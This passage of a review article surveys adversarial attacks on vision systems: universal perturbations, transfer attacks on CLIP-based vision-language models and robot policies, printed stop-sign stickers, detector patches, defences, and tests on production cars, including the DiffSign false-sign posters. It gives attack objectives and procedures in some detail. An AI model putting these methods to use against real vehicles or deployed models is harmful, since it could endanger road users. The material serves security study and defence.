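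Park and colleagues then measured how much a network could learn from the perturbations. They assigned each training image a random category, added the universal perturbation for that category, and used the category as the label, so that only the perturbation connected image and label. A network trained on these images classified 23.2 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, against about 10 per cent for guessing. A network trained with perturbations computed separately for each image classified 74.5 per cent correctly. A universal perturbation thus resembles its category to people but contains only a small part of what the network uses to recognise that category. Universal perturbations also transferred less well than per-image ones when the second network had to give the attacker's chosen label. This test is stricter than the table's, which counts any change of label.

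### What the attacker gains and gives up

An attacker can compute a universal perturbation before the attack, then apply it with one addition per picture, without needing to see the picture. Against a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, PGD with 20 steps would need 600 forward and backward passes every second, and the attacker would have to obtain each picture before the model did. Attackers can also reuse perturbations outside vision, where one fixed addition has got many malicious files past a malware scanner.

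The attacker still needs a way to add the perturbation to the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe this as relatively straightforward in real environments, which seems optimistic for a faint pattern that covers the whole image. The attacker would have to alter the files or the software between the camera and the model. Patches and stickers avoid this requirement because they are placed in the scene.

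The change must also be much larger. The 2016 figures imply that the smallest change that flips a typical ImageNet photograph has an ℓ2 length of about 50, so the universal budget of 2,000 is nearly 40 times as large. A survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), notes that a 4 per cent change is often faintly visible. Universal perturbations also succeed less often. Those in the table left 6 to 22 per cent of labels unchanged even on the networks used to compute them, whereas an attacker who can tailor the change to each image rarely fails against an ordinary network.

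A defender can also train a network to resist a fixed pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, added them to about half of its training images and trained it for five more rounds. They then computed a new perturbation against the retrained network, and the fooling rate fell from 93.7 to 76.2 per cent. A second cycle raised it to 80.0 per cent, and further cycles never got it below 76.2. Part of the difficulty is that many different patterns work. Shuffling the sample of images used to compute a perturbation was enough to produce new ones with little overlap. A defender who has obtained one pattern can screen for it, but the attacker can compute another.

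### Vision-language models

Recent work has moved from classifiers to vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. Many of them process images with a CLIP-type encoder, trained to turn an image and its caption into similar lists of numbers. Developers reuse these encoders widely, so a pattern that confuses many of them may affect products whose makers the attacker knows nothing about.

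Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for such a pattern with a budget of 12/255. They optimised it to make an encoder's output for the altered image as different as possible from its output for the original. They assembled up to 64 surrogate encoders but used only a few at each step, favouring those that the current pattern fooled least. With 16 surrogates, using one per step took 0.3 days on a graphics processor and worked about as well as using all 16, which took 8.0 days.

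They tested the patterns on nine encoders outside the surrogate pool and measured success as the relative drop in a model's score. On ImageNet the success rate was 63.4 per cent, which would take a model from 70 per cent accuracy to about 26. Across eight sets of images the average was 75.6 per cent with 64 surrogates and 48.4 per cent with one, while the best earlier method reached 51.6 per cent. The number and variety of surrogates evidently matter a great deal. *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024) used one surrogate. In a set of image-and-text search tests, its perturbations succeeded 87 to 96 per cent of the time on that model, but 11 to 73 per cent of the time on others. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes transfer as limited in some settings, especially with small budgets.

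Huang and colleagues also tested their strongest pattern on four complete vision-language models. The models' scores for describing pictures fell by 25 to 64 per cent, and their scores for answering questions about pictures fell by 4 to 67 per cent. These open models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current commercial ones.

Most of this damage consists of wrong or invented descriptions. Making the model produce a particular message is harder, although Huang and colleagues show examples with patterns computed for a chosen text. *VisInject* (2026) scores 6,615 pairs of responses separately for disruption and injection.

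### Robot policies

In robotics, a vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Researchers usually attack these models with a visible patch or a painted object. The attack is universal because one pattern is used for many tasks and for every frame of a task. Most of the tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The tests are closed-loop, meaning each movement changes the next camera image.

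Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, computed a patch on one version of the OpenVLA model (the surrogate) and used it on another, whose success rate fell from 98.25 to 5.75 per cent. In this best case for the attack, the target was derived from the surrogate, which had been trained on LIBERO tasks. With a surrogate trained on recordings of real robots instead, the success rate fell only to 40.25 per cent. Against versions of the target tuned separately for each group of tasks, the success rate under attack was 43.5 per cent with the first surrogate and 61.5 per cent with the second.

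A year later, *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported a broader test. The researchers computed a 25-centimetre square patch on a model called FastWAM, placed it under the object the robot had to move, and tried it on four other models without further adjustment. They also tested a square of random colours and adapted Lu and colleagues' method to FastWAM. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, from 400 trials per entry.

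| Model | No patch | Random square | Method of Lu and colleagues | Patch of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.5 | 62.3 | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 81.0 | 36.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 74.5 | 38.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 66.3 | 50.0 |
| π₀ | 93.0 | 76.3 | 49.0 | 26.0 |

The random square accounts for about half of the drop on FastWAM but little of the drop on LaWAM, so an unfamiliar object can easily disturb some of these models. The earlier method also looks much weaker here than in its best case.

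The patch's position matters almost as much as its pattern. When Liu and colleagues moved the patch to fixed spots on the table, the five models completed between 50 and 91 per cent of tasks. When the researchers put it under the second object in two-object tasks, the robots completed only 7 of 300 trials, but in 90 per cent of the failures the robots had already handled the first object correctly. An attacker could therefore choose which object the robot fails to handle just by moving the patch. Liu and colleagues report that printed copies also disrupted a real robot.

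Painted objects give similar results. *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) computed surface textures for a plate and a bowl, each for use across ten tasks, and they reduced average task success from 90.0 to 48.4 per cent. The textures transferred in only one direction between the two models studied. Those computed on π₀.₅ reduced OpenVLA's success to between 26 and 61 per cent, but those computed on OpenVLA left π₀.₅ at 92 per cent or more. OpenVLA was already fragile, since random noise on a bowl cut its success on one group of tasks from 77 to 53 per cent. These textures required the weights of the model they were computed on, but *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patterned sphere that an attacker can compute from a robot model's outputs alone.

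Researchers have studied universal attacks less in driving. They have computed universal patches against driving planners, but *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found no earlier evaluation of universal attacks on driving systems built around vision-language models.

### One sticker position for every traffic sign

Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, looked for a universal attack that needs no computed pattern. They used plain black or white rectangles and searched for a position that would make a network misread any sign. First they found the area common to all the signs, where a sticker would fit on each. Then they tried many sticker sizes at every position in that area and kept the combination that gave the highest average confidence in wrong answers. The search requires the network's scores but not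 its weights.

Etim and Szefer ran a small test on one network, LISA-CNN, digitally adding the stickers to three signs from Street View (stop, yield and merge). They tried six arrangements of one or two stickers on each sign, for 18 combinations in total. The network misclassified 16 of them, 15 as a pedestrian crossing. It classified the yield sign correctly with one white sticker and with two. The reported percentages, from about 24 to 95, are the network's confidence in its wrong answers, not success rates.

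They also chose the sticker positions using the same three signs they report results on, so the experiment doesn't show that the stickers would work on other signs. The best single black sticker was 40 per cent of the sign's size in one direction and 50 per cent in the other, large enough to hide much of the symbol or lettering. Some of the effect may therefore come from covering the sign.

A comparison with blank patches can separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the object. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch computed on two object detectors and tested digitally on a third. The third detector scored 52.1 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure with a plain white patch over the objects and 32.1 with the computed patch, so the pattern itself caused a further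 loss of 20 points.

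## Printed patches and the altered stop sign

A printed pattern has to work even after the printer shifts its colours and the camera records it at an unpredictable size, angle and brightness. Two experiments from 2017 showed how to compute patterns that withstand these changes, and later work on patches still uses their methods.

### The toaster sticker

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a computed sticker that made image classifiers report a toaster. In the demonstration, the VGG16 network labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. When the printed sticker was placed on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence.

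The patch p̂ is the one that maximises

average over x, t and l of [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here ŷ is the label the attacker wants, and A(p, x, l, t) is photograph x with patch p resized and rotated by t and pasted at position l. The attacker looks for the patch that gives "toaster" the highest average log-probability over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations. Because of the logarithm, raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.1 counts as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, so the optimisation concentrates on placements where the patch still fails.

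At each step, the attacker pastes the current patch at random placements into a batch of photographs, computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the patch's colours, and adjusts them. Averaging over photographs makes the patch universal, and averaging over placements prepares it for use in a real scene.

Brown and colleagues computed some patches on one ImageNet network, some on all five they used, and some on four to attack the fifth. They measured each success rate on 400 photographs, placing the patch at a random position in each. Larger patches worked better, and the computed patches did far better than a picture of a real toaster pasted in the same way. In their explanation, a classifier must give one label to a photograph that may contain several objects, so it learns to pick out the most conspicuous one, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

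Brown and colleagues demonstrated the printed patch but did not measure how often it worked. It had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture, perhaps partly because they had not optimised it for printing. They advised readers who printed the patch to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

### Why averaging helps a pattern survive the camera

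The averaging over placements is called expectation over transformation. Researchers had already used it on 3D-printed objects, including a turtle that a network classified as a rifle.

A pattern optimised for one exact view can rely on details that work only if each part of the pattern lands on a particular pixel. For example, black and white stripes that are each one pixel wide in that view turn plain grey from twice the distance, because every camera pixel then covers one stripe of each colour. If half of the training views come from that distance, the stripes have no effect there, and the optimisation gains more from broad shapes that are visible at both distances. A detail that raises the score at one angle and lowers it at another also tends to disappear, because its slopes cancel in the average. The final pattern consists mostly of features that push the score the same way in most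 views.

This protection covers only the kinds of change the attacker sampled, and sampling more of them can weaken the pattern. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, computed patches that hide cars from a detector in aerial images. A patch for the car's roof reduced the detector's confidence by 73 per cent on average. When they added simulated rain, fog and snow to the training views, the reduction was only 54 per cent, and the new patch also reduced confidence less than the original on test images with simulated weather. However, the weather-trained patch lowered the detector's overall accuracy slightly more, so which patch was stronger depends on the measure.

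### Printable colours, smoothness and a mask

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked road signs with a method they called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). The attacker minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over xᵢ of [ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ]

The first part keeps the change δ small, with λ setting how much its size matters. The last part pushes the model toward the wrong label y* that the attacker wants. J is the loss for that label, and each xᵢ is a different view of the sign. Tᵢ moves δ with the sign, so the sticker tilts when the sign does. Because simulated views can miss physical effects, Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs of signs at various distances and angles, as well as synthetic crops and brightness changes.

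M is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that deletes any change outside chosen regions. It is needed because an attacker can't put a pattern on the background behind a sign, which varies with the viewpoint. To choose the regions, Eykholt and colleagues first allowed changes anywhere on the sign but used a penalty that favours a few concentrated changes, which showed where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then placed sticker-shaped masks over those areas, some made to look like graffiti, and recomputed the pattern.

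The non-printability score (NPS) measures how far a pattern's colours are from those the printer can produce. For each colour in the pattern, the attacker multiplies its distances from all the printable colours, then adds up these products. A product is zero if the colour matches any printable one, so minimising the score moves the pattern's colours towards the printer's range.

Many later attacks add a term for smoothness called total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

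TV = Σ |P(i, j+1) − P(i, j)| + |P(i+1, j) − P(i, j)|

Broad patches of colour have a lower total than fine speckle and stay visible at distances where speckle blurs away. Too much weight on smoothness removes the detail that fools the model, so attackers look for a moderate weight.

### The stop-sign results

Eykholt and colleagues carried out white-box attacks on two classifiers they had built themselves. LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, recognised 17 kinds of American sign and was 91 per cent accurate on its test set. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with American stop signs swapped in, was 95.7 per cent accurate. For the stationary tests, they photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by tests, they filmed the sign with a phone on a car approaching along a straight road at up to 20 miles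 per hour, and classified every tenth frame.

| Altered sign | Classifier | Wrong label sought | Stationary views | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, covered by a printed poster | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stop, graffiti-style stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | not reported |
| Stop, black and white block stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
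| Right turn, altered arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 | not reported |
| Stop, block stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

Each stationary figure comes from only 15 views. The drive-by percentages come from neighbouring frames of a few short recordings, so they are weaker evidence than the same percentages from separate trials would be. The attack also often succeeded by only a narrow margin. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the sign with block stickers a 37 per cent score for "speed limit 45" and 31 per cent for "stop". Four of the five views in which the graffiti attack failed were also from 5 feet, but a car would have to start braking much farther away.

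The researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand, whereas a production car's software must first find the sign and will probably combine several frames before acting. When they cropped at random instead, the block stickers produced the intended label less often, with the rate falling to 70 per cent on LISA-CNN and 60 per cent on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave some wrong label 90 and 100 per cent of the time, respectively. This is strong evidence that the attack works against two research classifiers, but the experiment did not test a car's complete system. Other researchers later retested the attack on production vehicles.

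### Why a detector is harder to fool

Brown and colleagues expected their sticker to have much less effect on an object detector. A detector can report both a toaster and a banana, each in its own rectangle, whereas a classifier reports only one of them. Eykholt and colleagues cited an experiment in which altered road signs failed to fool the detectors of the time, but soon extended RP2 to the detector YOLO.

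A detector also usually places several boxes over the same object. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it heavily, so if a patch ruins only that box, the next most confident one takes its place. Woo and Lee therefore minimised the highest confidence score anywhere in the picture.

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked three stages of detection at once. One term in their loss lowers the confidence of boxes labelled "person", a second moves confident boxes away from the person's true position, and a third disturbs the overlaps that non-maximum suppression depends on. Removing any one of the three terms weakened the attack.

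### Transferable patches in 2026

An attacker rarely has the weights of the detector in a passing car, so much recent work concerns transfer attacks. Zhu and colleagues computed a patch on two surrogate detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and it left an unseen target, SSD, with an accuracy score of 32.1 out of 100. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, while the other two do both in one pass. An earlier patch, computed on YOLOv5 alone, left SSD at 37.5. When Zhu and colleagues replaced Faster R-CNN with SSD as a surrogate, SSD's score fell to 21.0, so access to the target still helped a good deal. They show photographs of printed patches working outdoors and indoors, but give no physical success rates.

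Yan and colleagues computed patches on each of eight detectors and tested them on the other seven. Each detector's output on unaltered pictures counted as a score of 100. On one set of pedestrian photographs, transferred patches reduced the scores to between 0.1 and 44.3. However, seven of the eight detectors belong to the YOLO family, so the test is less varied than it looks.

They then had volunteers wear a printed patch 24 centimetres square, and ran 20 trials at each of nine combinations of distance and angle. They report high success rates, but the longest distance was 1.5 metres. At 30 metres, the same patch would look one-twentieth as wide and as tall. The test is relevant to a camera at a door, but provides little evidence about a car that must stop for a pedestrian.

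A small pilot in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) shows that a patch's effect can fade when conditions change. The researchers optimised a patch for a bottle entirely in simulation, then printed it and photographed it four times. YOLOv5 labelled the original bottle a chair in one view and a television monitor in another. With the patch on two other bottles, the model still detected a bottle, once with 81 per cent confidence, although it drew the box in the wrong place.

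Woo and Lee ran the most detailed of these physical tests, using 7,351 video frames, but they had access to the detector's weights. They compared a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof with long strips laid on the ground around the car. In digital tests, the strips reduced the detector's confidence by 86 per cent and the roof patch by 73 per cent. When printed and filmed from about 40 metres up, the roof patches reduced it by 66 to 80 per cent, while the strips reduced it by 57 per cent in one test and 25 per cent in another. Woo and Lee attribute the reversal to the roof patch being more consistently visible. Digital rankings are therefore a poor guide to which attacks will work in print.

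### Finding and masking the patch

A patch covers only one region of a picture, so a defender can try to find that region and blank it out before the detector processes the picture. Some methods look for unusually busy texture, and others use a second network trained to recognise patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such defences on 94 kinds of patch and 11 detectors. Without a defence, the average accuracy score for detecting people was 30.7 out of 100. The best three defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76, while the weakest reached 56. PAD took around 30 seconds per picture, which is too slow for driving. It also did worse on 540 frames of printed patches, where it tended to mistake people for patches and erase them.

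These scores are for patches computed without taking the defence into account. An adaptive attacker can, for example, defeat a filter that detects sharp changes between pixels by adding a smoothness term to the loss. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, NAPGuard raised the score of Faster R-CNN from 46.4 to 85.8. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same combination with adaptive patches and measured 47.0, compared with 37.3 for the undefended detector. The two tests used different patches, but that can hardly explain so large a difference.

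Zheng and colleagues found that PAD resisted adaptive attacks well, and they attribute this partly to the difficulty of computing gradients through the large model PAD uses. That should worry a defender, since the robustness may only be gradient masking. Their explanation for two other defences, Jedi and Zmask, is more reassuring. Both look for properties that a patch seems to need to work, such as a high density of information, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch.

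The attacker can also use a larger pattern. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. It helped against adaptive patches of the usual size, but not against patches 1.5 times as wide. They then printed a pattern on a shirt and trousers, computed jointly against an undefended Faster R-CNN and two defended versions, and filmed two people turning in a circle in the clothes. The detector missed the person in 96 per cent of frames without a defence and in about 65 per cent or more with each of nine defences, seven of which were not used to compute the pattern. NAPGuard made no difference to the rate, perhaps because a whole outfit doesn't resemble the patches it was trained to find.

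### Certified masking

Certified defences avoid this contest by proving that no patch up to a stated size can change the answer. The best known, *PatchCleanser* (2021), works with any image classifier and never needs to find the patch:

1. Prepare a set of masks such that any patch of the assumed size, wherever it is, lies completely under at least one of them.
2. Classify the picture once under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
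3. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label and add every second mask in turn. If the label never changes, return it.
4. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

Suppose the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. When an attacker adds a patch, at least one mask hides it completely, and the classifier then gives the correct label whatever second mask the defender adds. If the classifier gives a wrong label under a different first mask, one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the correct label, so the defender can reject the wrong one. The method therefore returns the correct label whatever the patch contains. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives PatchCleanser's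 certified accuracy on ImageNet as 62.1 per cent for a square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 83.9 per cent.

Traffic signs are a harder case. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 2,000 pictures of German signs, with a patch covering 2.4 per cent of the picture. With normally trained classifiers, certified accuracy was between 1.7 and 4.8 per cent. A mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits that distinguish 30, 50 and 80. Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on pictures covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, which raised certified accuracy to between 53.5 and 60.0 per cent. With the defence in place, the better classifier labelled 93.7 per cent of unaltered signs correctly, compared with 99.2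 per cent for an ordinary, undefended one.

Their version uses 36 masks, so each picture needs at least 36 classifications and sometimes several hundred. Larger patches need larger masks, which hide more of the sign. An attacker can't break the guarantee within its limits, but it covers only a single square patch. An attacker can instead use several separate stickers, like those on the stop sign in the 2017 experiment.

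Certified defences also exist for detectors, but they perform worse in practice. When Zheng and colleagues put one patch in each picture, YOLOv3 scored about 69 with each of two certified defences and 87 with NutNet, which has no guarantee.

### Training on patches

The remaining option is adversarial training with patches instead of faint noise. Its main weakness, according to *IPG* (2025), is that a model may learn to resist only the shapes and positions used in training. Li and colleagues found a version of this problem in a Faster R-CNN trained only on square patches. It scored 35.4 against adaptive patches, slightly below the undefended model's 37.3, and close to zero against patterned clothing.

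Their solution, PBCAT, alters training pictures in two ways. For each object in a picture, the developer picks a random square, divides it into 64 smaller squares and alters the half where the loss is most sensitive. The developer also adds faint noise, limited to 4/255 of the pixel range, so that the whole picture contains some adversarial change. Li and colleagues kept the amount of computation close to that of ordinary training by using each gradient computation for both the attack and the training step.

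The table gives accuracy scores, out of 100, for detecting people. All the attacks were adaptive, and the two clothing patterns were computer renderings.

| Faster R-CNN | No attack | Patch | Repeating clothing pattern | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi (finds and masks) | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Trained on faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
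| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lowers the score on ordinary pictures by less than one point and is the only defence in the table that works tolerably well against all three attacks. The gain is less consistent on other detector designs. DN-DETR, a newer detector, scored only 16.8 against the repeating pattern after the same training. The physical evidence is four videos of people in clothes designed for earlier attacks, in which the trained detector found the wearer in most frames. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are sufficient because printed attacks are usually weaker than digital ones. That argument is reasonable for a fixed pattern but less reassuring against an attacker who can print several designs and keep the one that works best in front of a camera.

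## Traffic-sign recognition in four production cars

Many new cars read traffic signs with a camera. Some only show the speed limit on the dashboard, while others act on the signs. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, for instance, uses sign recognition to stop at stop signs and keep to speed limits. The 2017 stop-sign experiment tested stickers only on research classifiers. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried similar stickers on production cars.

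### Thirty combinations on a rooftop car park

Wang and colleagues tested three published hiding attacks, including RP2, the method behind the 2017 stickers, on four production car models from 2023 and 2024. Hiding attacks leave a real sign in place but stop the car from recognising it. The researchers didn't have the weights of the cars' sign-recognition models, so they computed each attack on two surrogate detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars. This gave six versions of the stickers, which they tested on five pairings of car and sign, for 30 combinations. The signs were stop signs and 25-mile-an-hour speed-limit signs. For each combination, they drove past the sign three times at 5 miles per hour, in daylight, on a rooftop car park.

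Two of the thirty combinations succeeded every time, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs, and the rest failed every time. No attack hid a speed-limit sign from any car. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the papers that introduced the attacks. Those papers tested research models, and work of this kind usually measures success per picture or video frame, whereas Wang and colleagues measured it per whole drive past a sign.

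Three runs are too few to say much about any one combination, because an attack that works a third of the time would still fail all three runs in about 30 per cent of tests. The 84 failed runs together are much stronger evidence. If each of those combinations had a 10 per cent chance of success per run and the runs were independent, the chance of 84 straight failures would be about 1 in 7,000.

### Cars that remember a sign

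Part of the explanation may be a feature that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. Once the car has recognised a sign, it keeps the result until it has driven past the sign's position, even if the camera loses sight of the sign. Three of the four cars did this after seeing a sign for only one second. This helps in ordinary driving, for example when a lorry blocks the view, and it also changes what an attacker has to achieve.

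Suppose the car's approach is divided into n intervals, each just long enough for the car to store a sign it recognises. Let pᵢ be the probability that the attack works in interval i. A hiding attack must work in every interval, because a single recognition puts the sign in memory. If the intervals are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(hiding) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In an appearing attack, the attacker makes the car detect a sign that isn't there. One success is enough, so the attack fails only if it fails in every interval:

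P(appearing) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The table gives both results, in per cent, for five intervals with the same probability in each.

| Success per interval | Sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 95.1 | over 99.999 |
| 90 | 59.0 | 99.999 |
| 70 | 16.8 | 99.8 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 96.9 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 67.2 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 41.0 |

A hiding attack has to work about 87 per cent of the time in each interval to succeed on half of all approaches, while an appearing attack has to work only about 13 per cent of the time.

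Assuming independence probably exaggerates this difference, because the sticker, camera and light stay much the same during one approach. An attack that works in one interval is therefore likely to work in the next. If attacks always worked either throughout an approach or not at all, the two kinds would have the same chance of success. Real approaches presumably fall between that extreme and full independence, so hiding would still be harder.

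But memory can't explain all 28 failures, because the one car without it also resisted every attack. Both successful attacks were on a car that had it. Poor transfer from the surrogates to the cars' own models is a likely reason for many of the failures. A stored map of speed limits could also protect a car, but Wang and colleagues surveyed 13 major manufacturers and found that 12 relied on cameras alone to recognise signs.

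The stickers in the two successful attacks must have been very reliable. If each drive has five independent intervals, an attack needs a success rate of about 95 per cent in each interval to have even odds of hiding the sign on three drives in a row.

UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study gave a more alarming account. The university said that stickers on signs can confuse self-driving vehicles and cause hazardous driving, but left out the low overall success rate. It also cited Waymo's 150,000 driverless rides a week, although the study tested consumer cars. In the same announcement, Ningfei Wang, the study's lead author, said that memorization makes signs harder to hide but makes spoofing a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

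### Older attacks under the new measure

Researchers usually report model-level success, the share of single frames in which the model's output is wrong. The two formulas estimate system-level success, which is whether the car ends up with the wrong sign after the whole approach. Wang and colleagues calculate that the two measures can differ by around 50 percentage points. They re-scored earlier attacks with the system-level measure, both on the surrogate detectors themselves (the white-box setting) and after transfer.

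This change can lower a hiding attack's score but never raise it, because the product of several probabilities is never larger than their average. It also affects white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's weights. The block stickers of 2017, one such attack, worked in 84.8 and 87.5 per cent of drive-by frames. If those rates applied equally to five independent intervals, the stickers would work in all five, and so hide the stop sign, on about 44 and 51 per cent of approaches. Only the full-size poster, which worked in every frame, would keep its score.

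An average over frames also hides where an attack fails. A sticker that always works in four intervals and never in the fifth has an average success rate of 80 per cent, but a car that remembers signs it has detected would recognise the sign every time.

The new measure can understate the danger of hiding attacks on stop signs, because it counts an attack as failed even if the car recognises the sign only in the last few metres, when it may be too late to stop. Late recognition matters less for a speed limit, which applies to the road beyond the sign.

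### What a slow test in daylight leaves open

The low speed probably made the signs harder to hide. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour but less than four seconds at 30, so the slower car has more chances to recognise the sign. The same sticker might therefore hide a sign more often at normal road speeds, but the study has no data on those speeds, or on rain or darkness.

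Wang and colleagues also had to reproduce the published attacks themselves, and an imperfect copy could fail where the original would have worked. They did not disclose which result belonged to which car. This protects owners, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a later software update has fixed the vulnerable stop-sign function.

No one seems to have retested the same attacks on the same cars. Two later studies tested new attacks on production vehicles, and both had much higher success rates. Qi Alfred Chen of UC Irvine co-authored all three studies, so the later two aren't fully independent checks.

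### A poster that the car reads as a speed limit

The formulas suggest that an attacker should prefer false signs. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, developed such an attack, called DiffSign, using a text-to-image model, the kind of program that draws a picture from a written description. The aim is a picture that a detector takes for a traffic sign and a person takes for graffiti or an advertisement. The attacker works as follows:

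1. Write a description of a sign in which something else replaces the part people rely on, such as a painted ghost in place of the word "STOP".
2. Generate a picture from it, crop it to the main object, and paste it into a street scene.
3. Run a surrogate detector on the scene and measure how far its confidence in "stop sign" falls short of the detection threshold.
4. Adjust the random noise from which the picture was generated, so that the shortfall shrinks while the picture still matches the ghost in the description. Then repeat.

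For step 3, the attacker averages

[ max(0, T − c) ]²

over the boxes that best overlap the object, where T is the threshold and c is a box's confidence. Boxes already above the threshold add nothing, so the optimisation works on those still below it. Without this term, the pictures fooled the detector less than 1 per cent of the time. Without the term for the description, they still worked, but the word "STOP" often came back.

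Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them from up to 30 metres away. Research detectors reported the false sign in 83.3 per cent of frames overall. The rate was lowest for the false stop sign at night, at 47.8 per cent. If that rate held in each of five independent intervals, the formula for appearing attacks would give a system-level success rate of 96 per cent.

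Ma and colleagues then drove two unnamed production cars past the posters, ten times for each arrangement, while someone in the back seat watched the display. The posters imitated a 5-kilometre-an-hour limit sign and, in tests of one car, a sign warning of children crossing. After each run, they drove away from the site and made sure the car's memory had cleared, so that one success couldn't count twice. The cars displayed the false sign in 97 per cent of runs. This is strong evidence that the attack works on those two cars in the conditions tested, a sunny afternoon.

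The posters are less subtle than the method suggests. Of 121 people shown the pictures, 21 per cent thought they contained a real sign, compared with 90 per cent for a genuine one, but only 41 per cent thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life. An attacker could instead print a counterfeit speed-limit sign, which should fool a camera at least as well. DiffSign's main advantage over a counterfeit is that most human drivers would ignore the poster.

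Ma and colleagues also tested what the attack exploits by removing one feature at a time from descriptions of a stop sign. Without the word "stop", only 19 per cent of people still recognised a stop sign, but the detector did so in 82 per cent of test images. Without the characteristic shape, the detector's rate was 62 per cent. The detector evidently relies more on shape and colour, while people rely more on the text.

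Existing defences helped little. With the patch filter NAPGuard, the attack still succeeded 83 per cent of the time. NutNet reduced the success rate to 44 per cent but also reduced the detection of genuine signs to 4 per cent. NutNet had been one of the best defences in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, which tested the detection of people. It may erase traffic signs because they are compact, high-contrast patterns like those it is meant to filter out. Ma and colleagues suggest training detectors to pay more attention to text, so that an attacker would have to include words that people would notice.

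Their work also supports the concern about reproduced attacks. They had no official source code for one of the older methods and found that the paper on another omitted details needed to rebuild it.

### Patches that shine only in headlights

Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, returned to hiding signs, using the retroreflective sheeting that road authorities already use. The sheeting sends light back towards its source, which makes signs bright for the driver whose headlights shine on them. The attacker sticks a patch of it on a sign in a matching colour, white on white or red on red. The patch is hard to notice by day, but at night it reflects the car's headlights and changes how the sign looks to the car's camera.

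The patch has no computed pattern. The attacker chooses only its position and size, by simulating the sign under daylight and headlights and looking for the patch that minimises

average of [ c(night) − c(day) ]

where c is the model's confidence in the correct sign. A low value means that the model fails at night but still works by day, so the car's owner has less chance of noticing a fault. The average covers different camera angles and lighting, as in expectation over transformation. The search needs the model's scores but not its gradients.

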